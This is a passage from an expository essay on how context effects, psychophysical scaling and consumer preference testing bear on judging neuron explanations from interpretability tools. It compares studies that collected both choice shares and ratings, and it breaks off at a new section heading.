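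These limits apply to stimuli that vary in a single respect. People can recognise hundreds of faces, which differ in many ways at once, as explanations do. But extra dimensions add less information than they give alone. Listeners got 2.5 bits from pitch alone and 2.3 from loudness alone, while those who judged both got 3.1 bits rather than the sum of 4.8. Some musicians with absolute pitch are exceptions to the limits and can identify 50 or 60 tones, which Miller said he could not explain.

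### Judging against the previous item

One possible explanation for the limit is that people don't have a stable scale in memory at all. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, propose a model in which people work out each answer from the previous one. In outline, the response to stimulus n is

$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{D_{n,n-1}}{\lambda} + \text{noise}$$

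Here F is the correct answer to the previous item, which the experimenter has just announced, D is the perceived difference between the two stimuli, and λ is the difference that corresponds to one step on the response scale. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 6 without needing to remember what a 6 sounds like.

In the full model, earlier differences also partly carry over into the newest one. This helps the model account for sequential effects, in which answers tend to shift toward the previous stimulus (assimilation) and away from those a few trials further back (contrast).

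Researchers disagree about whether people do the task this way. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accept that the model predicts most of the classical results, including the sequential effects, but not how long people take to respond. They had also found that people were more accurate after a large jump from one stimulus to the next, which the model could reproduce only by fitting other results less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when researchers fit it to individual trials, although it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against the model, and its title suggests that comparing a stimulus with the previous one may be hard. Even the relative account needs some long-term memory. Stewart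 and Matthews point out in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure* that people can't categorise unevenly spaced stimuli unless they know how the categories are laid out.

Anyone collecting ratings can leave this dispute open, because both sides are trying to explain the same sequential effects. When a judge rates 50 explanations in a row, the scores are not independent. If every judge reads the explanations in the same order, one that follows a terrible explanation will always have its rating shifted in the same direction. Randomizing the order spreads the effect over all the explanations, but each rating still contains it. Judges also aren't given a correct answer after each rating, so nothing corrects them if their use of the scale drifts.

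### Judging against the whole set

Harry Helson, an American psychologist, developed a more general theory of context in the 1940s. People judge a stimulus, Helson thought, against a neutral point called the adaptation level, which moves with experience. It is a weighted geometric mean of three things:

$$A = \bar{X}^{\,p} B^{\,q} R^{\,r}, \qquad p + q + r = 1$$

X̄ is the geometric mean of the items that people are judging, B is the background, and R is the remaining effect of past experience. Suppose people lift weights of 200, 250, 300, 350 and 400 grams. The geometric mean is 291 grams, so if nothing else matters, 300 grams will seem slightly heavy. If they also lift a 900-gram weight before each one, and this background has an exponent of 0.2, the adaptation level rises to 291^0.8 × 900^0.2, or about 365 grams, and the same 300 grams will seem light.

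Allen Parducci doubted that an average could capture the effect of a whole set. In experiments with colleagues published in 1960, the neutral point followed the midpoint of the range and the median of the items, and not their mean. Parducci's range–frequency theory, from 1965, explains this as a compromise between two habits. People place an item according to where it falls between the lowest and highest items, and they also try to use all the categories about equally often, which makes the item's rank important. With S for an item's value and N for the number of items,

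$$R_i = \frac{S_i - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{\text{rank}_i - 1}{N - 1}, \qquad J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

The weight w is often close to one half. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating is then 1 + 6J.

Imagine that we could measure clarity from 0 to 100, and that judges rate an explanation with a clarity of 50 as part of three different sets:

| Clarity of all five explanations | Range value R | Frequency value F | Predicted rating of the 50 |
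|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, **50**, 90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| 10, **50**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 40, **50**, 70, 80, 90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.35 |

The explanation's rating falls by one and a half points when better explanations replace the ones at 20 and 30, even though the ends of the range stay the same. It falls by almost another point when the worst explanation in the set improves from 10 to 40. Lee and colleagues' judges saw all five descriptions of a neuron together, so their rating of each one probably depended in part on the others.

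In the formula, adding 10 to the clarity of every explanation in a set does not change R, F or the predicted ratings. So if judges each year rate only that year's tools, an improvement shared by all the tools can disappear from ratings, as it does from win rates. It is unlikely to disappear completely, because real judges also remember explanations they have read elsewhere. But ratings that look absolute may still be relative to a context that nobody recorded.

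### Together and apart

When judges see only one item, they have to supply their own context. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary, planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the dictionary that looked new and $20 for the one with the torn cover. This $4 difference could easily be chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was clear (p < 0.001).

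Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. When they see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the number of entries, so it starts to affect their judgement.

If this is right, giving people a standard should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices that students were willing to pay:

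| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One only | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | One only | $222 | $177 |

In another experiment, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 on the basis of an unfamiliar test. Without further information, students gave an applicant who had scored 1,100 an average rating of 5.1, and one who had scored 1,400 only 5.8. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. An absolute rating can therefore barely reflect something that judges care about. Hsee and colleagues also cite a survey in which people offered an average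 of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Explanations probably have attributes that are easy to judge and attributes that are hard to judge too. A judge who reads one explanation can see whether it is fluent, but may have no idea whether it covers most of what influenced the model or only a small part. A second explanation that mentions three more influences would make it obvious that the first was incomplete.

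### When less looks better

The dictionary buyers faced a real trade-off, since a torn cover is a genuine defect. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, found that people can also prefer an option that is simply worse. In each row of this table, the first option contains more of what people were paying for:

| Options | Average price when seen separately | Average price when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
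| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup, or 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $1.66, $2.26 | $1.85, $1.56 |
| Life-size drawings of a full cup, or a smaller overfilled one | $1.80, $2.23 | $2.02, $1.81 |
| 40 pieces of dinnerware with 31 intact, or 24 pieces, all intact | $23.25, $32.69 | $32.03, $29.70 |

The larger set's 31 intact pieces included the same 24 as the smaller set. People who saw only one set seem to have judged the number of intact pieces against the size of the set, just as people judged the amount of ice cream against the size of its cup.

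Hsee also asked 83 students how generous a friend was to give them a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The scarf scored 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6 and the coat 5.00. Parducci's range measure gives the scarf 0.89 and the coat 0.01, so the coat would have scored far lower if the students had judged by range alone.

Vonasch and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated these studies and called the result "mostly successful". A talk about the replication, which had 403 participants, gives the effect sizes in standard deviations (*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, 2025). When people saw only one option, the preference for the lesser one rose from 0.70 in the original study to 0.99 in the replication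 for the gifts, but fell from 0.74 to 0.32 for the ice cream and from 0.97 to 0.76 for the dinnerware. There was weaker support for the prediction that people prefer the option with more when they see both side by side. So the evidence that separate judgements go wrong in these cases is stronger than the evidence that seeing both options corrects them.

### Differences that comparison exaggerates

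Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people who compare options overestimate how much the difference between them will matter later, when they live with only one. They asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each saw a single figure.

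| Copies sold | Happiness, all figures in view | Happiness, one figure in view | Range–frequency prediction for all in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

Students who saw only one figure predicted they would be unhappy with no sales and about equally happy with any of the other figures. Those who saw all four predicted a large gain in happiness from each further 80 copies. The last column applies Parducci's formula to the four figures. Its results are within 0.7 points of every rating in the joint condition, although the formula uses no information about poetry or happiness. So the students may have spread the four figures across the scale because they had nine points to use, and not because they really expected to be miserable with 80 sales.

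Another of Hsee and Zhang's experiments is harder to explain in this way, because it involved a choice and a real experience. Students could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Among those who could choose, 65% took the failure and the larger chocolate. But when other students were given one task without knowing about the other, those who wrote about a success were much happier than those who wrote about a failure (2.4 against −0.7 on a scale from −4 to 4). The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

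Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original studies with 824 online participants. They replicated the poetry result, but not the study in which people overestimated the difference between reading 10 and 25 words, whether all pleasant or all unpleasant, though their participants copied and pasted the words instead of reading them. Anvari and colleagues describe the support for distinction bias as mixed. Distinction bias also shouldn't occur with attributes people already know how to judge. When Hsee and Zhang replaced book sales with a professor's grade, the joint and separate ratings were almost the same.

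Comparing two options can change the ratings of both. In *Will Products Look More Attractive When Presented Separately or Together?*, Hsee and Leclerc (1998) report that unattractive products look better side by side than they do alone, while attractive ones look worse. If the same is true of explanations, a team that presents two poor versions together will get inflated ratings for both. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia found in four studies that people tend to average information when they judge one package alone and add it up when they compare two. Adding a minor but accurate sentence to an explanation could therefore lower its rating when it is judged alone and raise its win rate in comparisons.

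### Which judgement to trust

Hsee considered a company that has two versions of some software and wants to know which one customers will prefer. It can give both versions to one group or give each version to a separate group, and the two tests may produce different answers. Hsee recommends the side-by-side test for finding out which version is objectively better, because it exposes differences that people would otherwise miss. Separate tests may be better for predicting how satisfied customers will be, because most customers will only use one version. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers in a shop and buys the ugly pair because it sounds slightly better than the attractive one. At home, the shopper has no other pair to compare it with and can't hear the difference, but has to look at the ugly loudspeakers every day.

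This reasoning applies only partly to interpretability tools. The owner of the attractive speakers loses nothing by not hearing the distortion, but an engineer who reads a single explanation and doesn't realise that it omits the real cause of a fault will still miss the fault. Seeing a better explanation beside it may make the omission obvious, but a side-by-side comparison may also highlight smoother wording that helps nobody. In both cases, judges could clearly prefer one explanation when they see the two together, yet rate them similarly when they see them separately. To distinguish the two cases, the team has to find out whether engineers who get the preferred explanation find more faults.

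## Preference tests and liking scales in sensory evaluation

A food company that wants to replace a product with a new version can ask consumers which of the two they prefer, or how much they like each one. The standards organisation ASTM International distinguishes these questions in its *Standard Guide for Acceptance and Preference Testing with Consumers* (2026). According to the guide, a product is acceptable if it meets a minimum criterion for liking, while a preferred product is one that shoppers may choose more often, other things being equal. The guide warns that consumers can prefer one product to another without finding it acceptable.

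### How the two tests work

In a paired preference test, each person gets two samples in plain containers marked with random codes, and half the people taste the new version first. They then say which they prefer, sometimes with "no preference" as a third option. If consumers have no preference overall, each product should get about half the choices, so the researcher calculates whether the actual split could easily have happened by chance. With 80 people, at least 50 have to choose the same product for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a smaller preference takes more people. In an example from ASTM (2012), a company that wants a 90% chance of detecting a 60:40 split needs about 260 people.

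Researchers usually measure liking with the nine-point hedonic scale. *Hedonic scaling* (Lim, 2011) traces it to a US military food institute, which began work on it in 1947 because paired comparisons were too cumbersome. Comparing every pair of 20 foods takes 190 comparisons, while rating them takes 20 ratings. The scale, which David Peryam and Francis Pilgrim described in a 1957 paper, runs from "dislike extremely" (1) through "neither like nor dislike" (5) to "like extremely" (9), with "slightly", "moderately" and "very much" in between on each side. People taste the products one at a time, in varying order, and rate their overall liking before answering any detailed questions. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Two-Sample Acceptance and Preference Testing With Consumers* (2015) explains that asking about details first can make people more critical, and reports that US companies commonly use 100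 to 150 people.

The scale has known defects. In the 1950s Thurstone, Peryam and a colleague studied its labels and found that the steps between them were unequal, but by then it was so popular that nobody changed it. People also avoid the two ends in case something better or worse comes later, so they often use only seven of the nine points.

ASTM recommends a preference test when a company needs to know which of two products people will choose, and a liking test when it needs to know how much people like each one and how large the difference is.

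### Winning when people like neither product

An old study of toothpaste shows why a company might want both a preference test and a liking scale. In *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II*, people chose between two toothpastes, R and W, and rated both, along with their usual brand, on a five-point liking scale. Those in the national panel who preferred W gave it an average of 4.1 and R only 2.5, but they gave their usual brand 4.0, barely less than W. The study raises the question of whether the people who preferred R had simply chosen "the lesser of two evils".

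Rankings have the same weakness. In *Study of Consumer Liking of Six Chinese Vinegar Products*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2022) had 76 people smell six vinegars and score them from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "just so, so". Potato vinegar came first with an average of 3.60. The ranking alone would not show that, on average, people slightly disliked the winner. The differences between the six averages were also small enough that they could be due to chance.

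Even when people like the winner, its lead may be smaller than the win rate suggests. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau (2025), in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B, A Must Be Much Better*, start with a simple calculation. Suppose people rate two products from 1 to 10 and every pair of unequal ratings is equally likely. Those who prefer A then rate it 3.67 points higher on average, and those who prefer B do the reverse. If 90% prefer A, the overall difference is

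$$0.9 \times 3.67 - 0.1 \times 3.67 \approx 2.9$$

The difference is less than a third of the largest possible, even though nine in ten people agree. Real ratings don't have to follow this pattern, but large collections of joke, beer and film ratings came close to it. The main exception is a product that people either love or hate, for which the difference can be much larger.

Overton and colleagues found that people don't expect this. They told a group of master's students that 90% of tasters had rated one wine above another on a scale from 1 to 6. Only 7% picked the most likely difference in average rating, which was between 0 and 1 point. In another experiment, people chose between a hotel at $125 a night and one at $98. When they saw average ratings of 87 and 75 out of 100, 42% chose the more expensive hotel. When they instead read that 70% of people had rated that hotel higher, 76% chose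 it. Readers of a report on an interpretability tool could easily make the same mistake with an 80% win rate.

### When the same people take both tests

Giving both tests to the same people can show how well the tests agree. Overton and colleagues asked 499 people to read two jokes, choose the funnier one and then rate each from 1 to 10. Nobody rated the rejected joke higher, and only 14 people rated the two equally. This is impressive agreement, but people rated the jokes right after choosing, so they may have been trying to be consistent.

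The tests also agreed in a study of cashews from two supermarkets. In *Implicit and Explicit Consumer Perceptions of Cashews* (Lopez-Navarro, Montero-Vicente and colleagues, 2025), 80 people rated both brands on a nine-point scale and then chose one. Brand B had the higher average, 6.95 to 6.36, and 52 of the 80 chose it. The ratings also show that people liked the losing brand.

Individual answers seem to be less stable when products are very similar. The software company Compusense (2018) compared several kinds of preference test, using classic and lightly salted chips, and fruit drinks with 8% and 7% sugar. Even people who were consistent within one kind of test were inconsistent from one kind to another. Compusense suggests relying on combined results when the differences are this small.

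In theory, ratings should be more sensitive than choices because they record how much each person prefers one product. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, each person's two ratings are unrelated, and the true difference is half a point. A study using ratings would need about 63 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 64% of people would prefer the better product, and a study using choices would need about 100 people to have the same chance of detecting that preference. But real ratings are whole numbers, so some people with a slight preference give both products the same score. For the cashews, the choices gave slightly stronger evidence than the ratings (p of about 0.01, against 0.017). One study isn't enough to show which test is more sensitive in practice.

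The two tests can also point in opposite directions without anyone being inconsistent. Imagine 100 people who fall into two groups:

| Group | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 7 | 6 | A |
| 40 people | 3 | 8 | B |
| Everyone | 5.4 (average) | 6.8 (average) | A wins 60% |

A wins the preference test because more people prefer it, but B has the higher average liking score because the people who prefer B feel much more strongly. A company that launched A would please 60 people slightly more and lose most of the other 40. If the two groups were the same size and had exactly opposite tastes, the win rate would be 50% and the average scores would be equal, just as if the products were identical.

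ASTM therefore advises researchers to look at the whole distribution of ratings. If it has two peaks, they can sort people into groups with similar tastes, called segments, and calculate the averages for each. Liang and colleagues sorted their 76 participants into three segments, each with different favourites. The largest gave all six vinegars an average below 4, while another gave three of them an average above 4. These segments call for some caution, because k-means clustering, the method used, will divide people into groups even if their ratings are random. The participants' home regions offer some independent support. People from Sichuan, Chongqing and Hunan tended to like one set of three vinegars, and people from several northern provinces tended to like the other set. But almost half the participants had been living in Beijing, so some regional groups must have been small.

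### Preferences between identical samples

In 1980 Ennis and Collins reported a study in which consumers received two cigarettes by post, both from the same production run. The consumers compared them on qualities such as flavour and aftertaste and said which they preferred. Forty per cent preferred cigarette A, 40% preferred B, and 20% had no preference.

Researchers now call this a placebo pair, and they have found similar results with food. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, tested more than 2,000 people. When people compared identical potato chips, only about 30% chose "no preference". Moving this option on the answer sheet made no significant difference, but providing two or three such options raised the share to as much as 60%. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, found that culture also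 matters, with 24% of Americans but only 9% of Japanese participants reporting no preference between identical grapefruit juices. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found slightly fewer false preferences with liking scales, though most people still reported one.

A likely reason is that a preference test implies there is something to prefer. Some of the preferences may also be real, since two chips from the same bag are never exactly alike and, in Thurstone's model, even the same sample makes a different impression each time. We can extend that model by assuming that people report a preference only if their two impressions differ by more than some amount τ. If δ is the true difference in latent quality, then

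$$P(\text{no preference}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau - \delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\tau - \delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For identical samples δ is zero, so a "no preference" share of 30% means that τ is 0.54σ, and a share of 60% means that it is 1.19σ. Adding options to the answer sheet therefore more than doubled the difference that people seemed to need before they stated a preference, although the chips hadn't changed. A "no preference" share is hard to interpret without knowing what people would say about identical samples in the same test.

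Alfaro-Rodriguez, Angulo and O'Mahony (2007), in *Be your own placebo*, proposed measuring this directly by giving each person both a real pair and a placebo pair. The answers to the placebo pair provide the expected frequencies for a statistical test. The order of the pairs may matter, because for some products people are more likely to answer "no preference" when the placebo pair comes second.

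Another approach is to establish a standard placebo result for a whole product category, which Ennis and Ennis called an identicality norm. Suppose that 45 people out of 100 prefer A, 45 prefer B and 10 have no preference. The win rate is 50%, which suggests that nobody can tell the products apart. But if the norm is 24% "no preference", as for Hasegawa's American participants, we would expect a split of about 38, 24 and 38. The usual chi-squared statistic is

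$$\chi^2 = \frac{(45-38)^2}{38} + \frac{(10-24)^2}{24} + \frac{(45-38)^2}{38} \approx 10.7$$

A statistic above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level, so the company has evidence of two segments with opposite tastes. With the Japanese norm of 9%, the same answers give a statistic of 0.1 and no evidence of segments. A company that used the wrong norm could develop two products for segments that don't exist.

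This calculation also treats the norm as exactly known. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that the test Ennis and Ennis had suggested gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the 24% came from a separate group of 100 people, a standard chi-squared comparison of the two groups would give 6.9 instead of 10.7. Christensen and colleagues compared five tests and identified two that work well with samples of the usual size.

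Researchers can also use the placebo pair to remove people who report a preference when there is nothing to prefer, as Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe in *Paired Preference Tests*, but this often leaves only 20% to 35% of the original sample.

### Action standards

An action standard is a rule, set before the test, for what result will count as success. For example, a biscuit company might decide to launch a new recipe only if it beats the current one in a preference test and scores at least 7 for liking. If the new recipe wins but scores only 5.2, the company keeps revising it. Agreeing on the rule in advance makes it harder to overlook a low liking score because the recipe won.

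In ASTM's guide to two-sample tests, even the action standard for liking is relative, because it depends on how the product's score compares with the other product's. That is enough if the company already knows the other product is good. An entirely new kind of product may have nothing suitable to compare it with, so ASTM suggests using a benchmark score from earlier tests. The guide also warns that a non-significant preference does not prove that two products are equally good. Showing that they are takes a different kind of test, with roughly 200 to 500 people.

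*Development of Cereal Bars Enriched with Andean Grains and Patagonian Calafate* uses a fixed minimum, counting a bar as well accepted if its "acceptability index" is at least 70%. It also asks people whether they would buy the bar, on a scale from "definitely would not" to "definitely would". The index is the average score divided by the highest score the product received, so a single high score can lower it. On a nine-point scale, a bar with an average of 4.9 passes if nobody gave it more than 7, but fails with the same average if one person gave it a 9. Dividing by the top of the scale avoids this problem. By that measure, both brands of cashews would pass, with 71% and 77%, and the top-ranked vinegar would fail, with 51%.

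The context effects that psychophysicists found can also affect a minimum score. Because of them, Lim considers untrained consumers' ratings appropriate only for comparing products, not for saying how much people like them. In one experiment Lim describes, people tasted weak and full-strength juices. They liked the weak ones less if they had been told that all of them were fruit juices than if they had been told that the weak ones were "commercial drinks". ASTM does think that ratings show whether people like a product, but cautions that other products in the test may influence them. Lim's objection seems right about a small difference, such as 6.8 in one year and 7.1 in the next. It is less convincing for a product that scores 3, though even then the company should check what else people tasted. Including a familiar product in every test, as the toothpaste researchers did, helps show whether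 people's use of the scale has changed. Labelled magnitude scales, which place verbal labels at measured distances along a line, are another attempt to make ratings more comparable.

### How far the analogy goes

Most of this test design would also work for interpretability tools. The team with two versions of an explanation tool could hide which version produced each explanation, vary the order, and decide in advance what win rate and ratings it needs. It could also ask judges to rate a tool they already use, and check whether the engineers who debug models prefer a different version from everyone else.

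Placebo pairs would need adjusting, because judges can easily see that two copies of a text are identical, which is harder to tell with two cups of juice. The team could instead show two explanations of the same activation from separate runs of the same version. If judges nearly always prefer one of those, a low "no preference" share in the real comparison doesn't show that they noticed a difference between the versions.

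The rules about whom to ask only partly apply to interpretability tools. ASTM strongly discourages companies from using their own employees in preference and liking tests, and it rules out trained tasters, who approach food too analytically. But the intended users of an interpretability tool may well be the company's own engineers, and their training is part of what makes them the right people to ask. It would still be wise to leave out the people who built the tool. ASTM makes an exception for functional questions, such as whether a package is easy to open, which employees may be able to answer. Whether a tool helps an engineer find a fault is also a functional question.

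The analogy fails on the criterion for success. A company that wants to sell a good-smelling vinegar cares whether people like the smell, but engineers can like an explanation and be misled by it. Food also has properties that tasters can't detect. Cashews, for example, can contain mycotoxins, which are poisons produced by mould. High ratings from 80 tasters would not show that the nuts were safe, so someone would have to measure the toxins. Similarly, someone has to check whether an explanation matches what the model did.

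Asking judges for their reasons can't replace this check. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the containers' contents and asked the shoppers to taste their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Judges who say they chose an explanation because it was more accurate may be just as sincere, but the team would still have to test its accuracy.

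## Studies that collect choices and ratings of the same items

Several research teams have asked the same people, or the same AI judges, both to choose between items and to rate them. Most of these studies are about chatbot answers, paintings or recorded speech, but two are about explanations of neurons.

### Five prompts for explaining neurons

In 2023 Lee and colleagues tried to improve OpenAI's automatic descriptions of neurons in GPT-2. The models are out of date, but the results are still a clear example of what a choice share leaves out. OpenAI's prompt gave the explainer, the language model that writes the descriptions, a long list of tokens and their activations. Lee and colleagues tried four shorter prompts. One of them, Summary, contained the plain text and a list of the tokens on which the neuron activated most strongly. Another, Highlight, put square brackets around those tokens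 in the text instead of listing them. The other two used both the brackets and the list, and one of them also included the activation values.

Five of the authors acted as judges because they thought the job needed too much care and expertise for crowd workers. Each judge looked at one neuron from each of GPT-2's 48 layers, rated the neuron's five descriptions from 1 to 5 and picked the best, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. They did this for descriptions by GPT-3.5 and by GPT-4, making 240 choices for each explainer.

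| Prompt | Mean rating, GPT-3.5 | Chosen best, GPT-3.5 | Mean rating, GPT-4 | Chosen best, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 3.49 | 14.2% | 4.37 | 20.4% |
| Summary | 4.31 | 32.5% | 4.40 | 20.4% |
| Highlight | 4.05 | 17.9% | 4.27 | 17.9% |
| Brackets and list | 4.20 | 20.4% | 4.35 | 21.7% |
| Brackets, list and values | 3.84 | 15.0% | 4.31 | 19.6% |

Judges chose the Highlight description 43 times out of 240 with each explainer, but its average rating rose from 4.05 with GPT-3.5 to 4.27 with GPT-4. Summary's share of choices fell from 32.5% to 20.4% even though its rating rose slightly, because the other descriptions improved more. Across all five prompts, the average rating rose from 3.98 to 4.34, while the average share stayed at 20%, as it must with five options.

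It is less clear that the descriptions themselves improved. Lee and colleagues also measured fidelity, correlating predicted with real activations as Choi and colleagues did, and the prompts' average scores were only about 0.17 to 0.21. Those averages include neurons picked at random, whereas the judges saw only neurons that OpenAI's method had already explained fairly well. On neurons like the ones the judges saw, Highlight scored 0.26 with GPT-3.5 and 0.22 with GPT-4. A correlation of 0.22 means the predictions account for about 5% of the variation in the real activations. Judges gave descriptions like these an average of 4.27 out of 5.

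The low scores are probably partly due to the model that made the predictions. Lee and colleagues couldn't use GPT-4 for this, so they used a version of GPT-3.5. That might also explain why all five prompts scored lower with GPT-4 as the explainer, since a GPT-3.5 model may work better with another GPT-3.5 model's wording. The two samples of neurons also differed. On 19 artificial neurons with known functions, GPT-4's descriptions were closer to the right answer for every prompt, which supports the judges. But the study doesn't connect a rating of 4.27 to any task someone could do with the description.

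### A winner that lost its lead

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presented Describe-and-Dissect, a method for explaining neurons in image classifiers. One model captions the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and GPT-3.5 lists five concepts that the captions share. Another model then generates new images of each concept, and the method picks a concept largely by how strongly its images activate the neuron.

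Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten images that activated a neuron most strongly, along with descriptions of the neuron from four methods. The workers rated their agreement with each description from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and selected the best one. They completed 2,400 evaluations for the network ResNet-50 and 600 for the smaller ResNet-18.

| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen best, ResNet-50 | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen best, ResNet-18 |
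|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

In Bai and colleagues' study, workers were more than twice as likely to choose Describe-and-Dissect as to choose the best older method, but its rating was only about half a point higher than CLIP-Dissect's on a five-point scale. Readers who see only the choice shares will probably imagine a larger gap in quality, as people did in Overton and colleagues' hotel experiment.

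The ratings may also have depended on context. Describe-and-Dissect averaged 3.97 in a smaller study of ResNet-50 that compared it with a version lacking its final selection step, down from 4.15 in the larger study. Different neurons could account for this, but range–frequency theory also predicts a lower rating when a close rival replaces three weaker ones. Bai and colleagues also used the ten images that their own method had identified, on the grounds that it searched the largest collection, so workers judged the other methods' descriptions against images that those methods might not have used.

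A year later, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, objected to the whole approach of showing people only the strongest images. Imagine a collection of 1,000 images, and a neuron with an activation of 10 for each of 10 pugs, 6 for each of 90 other dogs, and 0 for everything else. The ten strongest images are all pugs, so a worker who sees only those will probably prefer the description "pugs" to "dogs". To see how well each description fits the neuron across the whole collection, we can calculate

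$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image i, $c_i$ is 1 if the image shows the described concept and 0 if it doesn't, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. The correlation is 0.48 for "pugs" and 0.98 for "dogs".

Oikarinen and colleagues used this correlation as their criterion. Crowd workers saw 15 images at a time and marked the ones that showed the concept, without judging the description itself. The researchers then calculated the correlation from these marks. Labelling every image in the collection would have cost about $600 for each description, so they sampled 90, favouring images that were likely to contribute a lot to the sum, and used weights to correct for this.

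They also had to deal with workers' mistakes, which affected about 13% of labels. If only 1% of images show a concept, workers with this error rate will correctly mark about 9 images in every 1,000 and wrongly mark 129. Two workers looked at each image, and the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept was really there. When both workers mark an image, the probability is

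$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

Another version of the calculation replaced the fixed 1% with a separate starting estimate for each image, provided by an image-recognition model called SigLIP.

Describe-and-Dissect had an average correlation of 0.12 across two networks and both versions of the calculation. CLIP-Dissect, which workers in the earlier study had chosen less than half as often, averaged 0.16, and the best method, Linear Explanations, averaged 0.19. Favouritism is unlikely to explain these results, because Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng helped to develop all three methods.

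It would be easy to conclude that choices had given the wrong answer and an absolute measure the right one. But the response format was only one of several differences between the studies:

| | Bai and colleagues | Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What workers did | Rated four descriptions and chose one | Marked images that showed a concept |
| Criterion | Match to the ten strongest images | Correlation with activations across the collection |
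| Neurons | Four layers each of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | One late layer each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer |
| Language model inside Describe-and-Dissect | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |

The change of language model probably did little harm, since Bai and colleagues found that even the older Llama 2 did better than GPT-3.5 at this job. The choice of neurons mattered more. Most of Describe-and-Dissect's deficit came from the vision transformer, which the earlier crowd study did not include. On ResNet-50, the one network in both studies, its big lead among crowd workers shrank to roughly a tie with CLIP-Dissect. It was slightly ahead with the fixed starting estimate (0.158 to 0.150) and slightly behind with SigLIP's (0.166 to 0.182).

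The change of criterion seems the most likely reason for that. In the earlier study, the workers' ratings also favoured Describe-and-Dissect, so switching from choices to ratings would not have changed the order. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that methods based only on the strongest images produce descriptions that are too specific, like "pugs" in the invented example, and that methods using large language models are less consistent from one neuron to the next.

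### How often the two formats disagree

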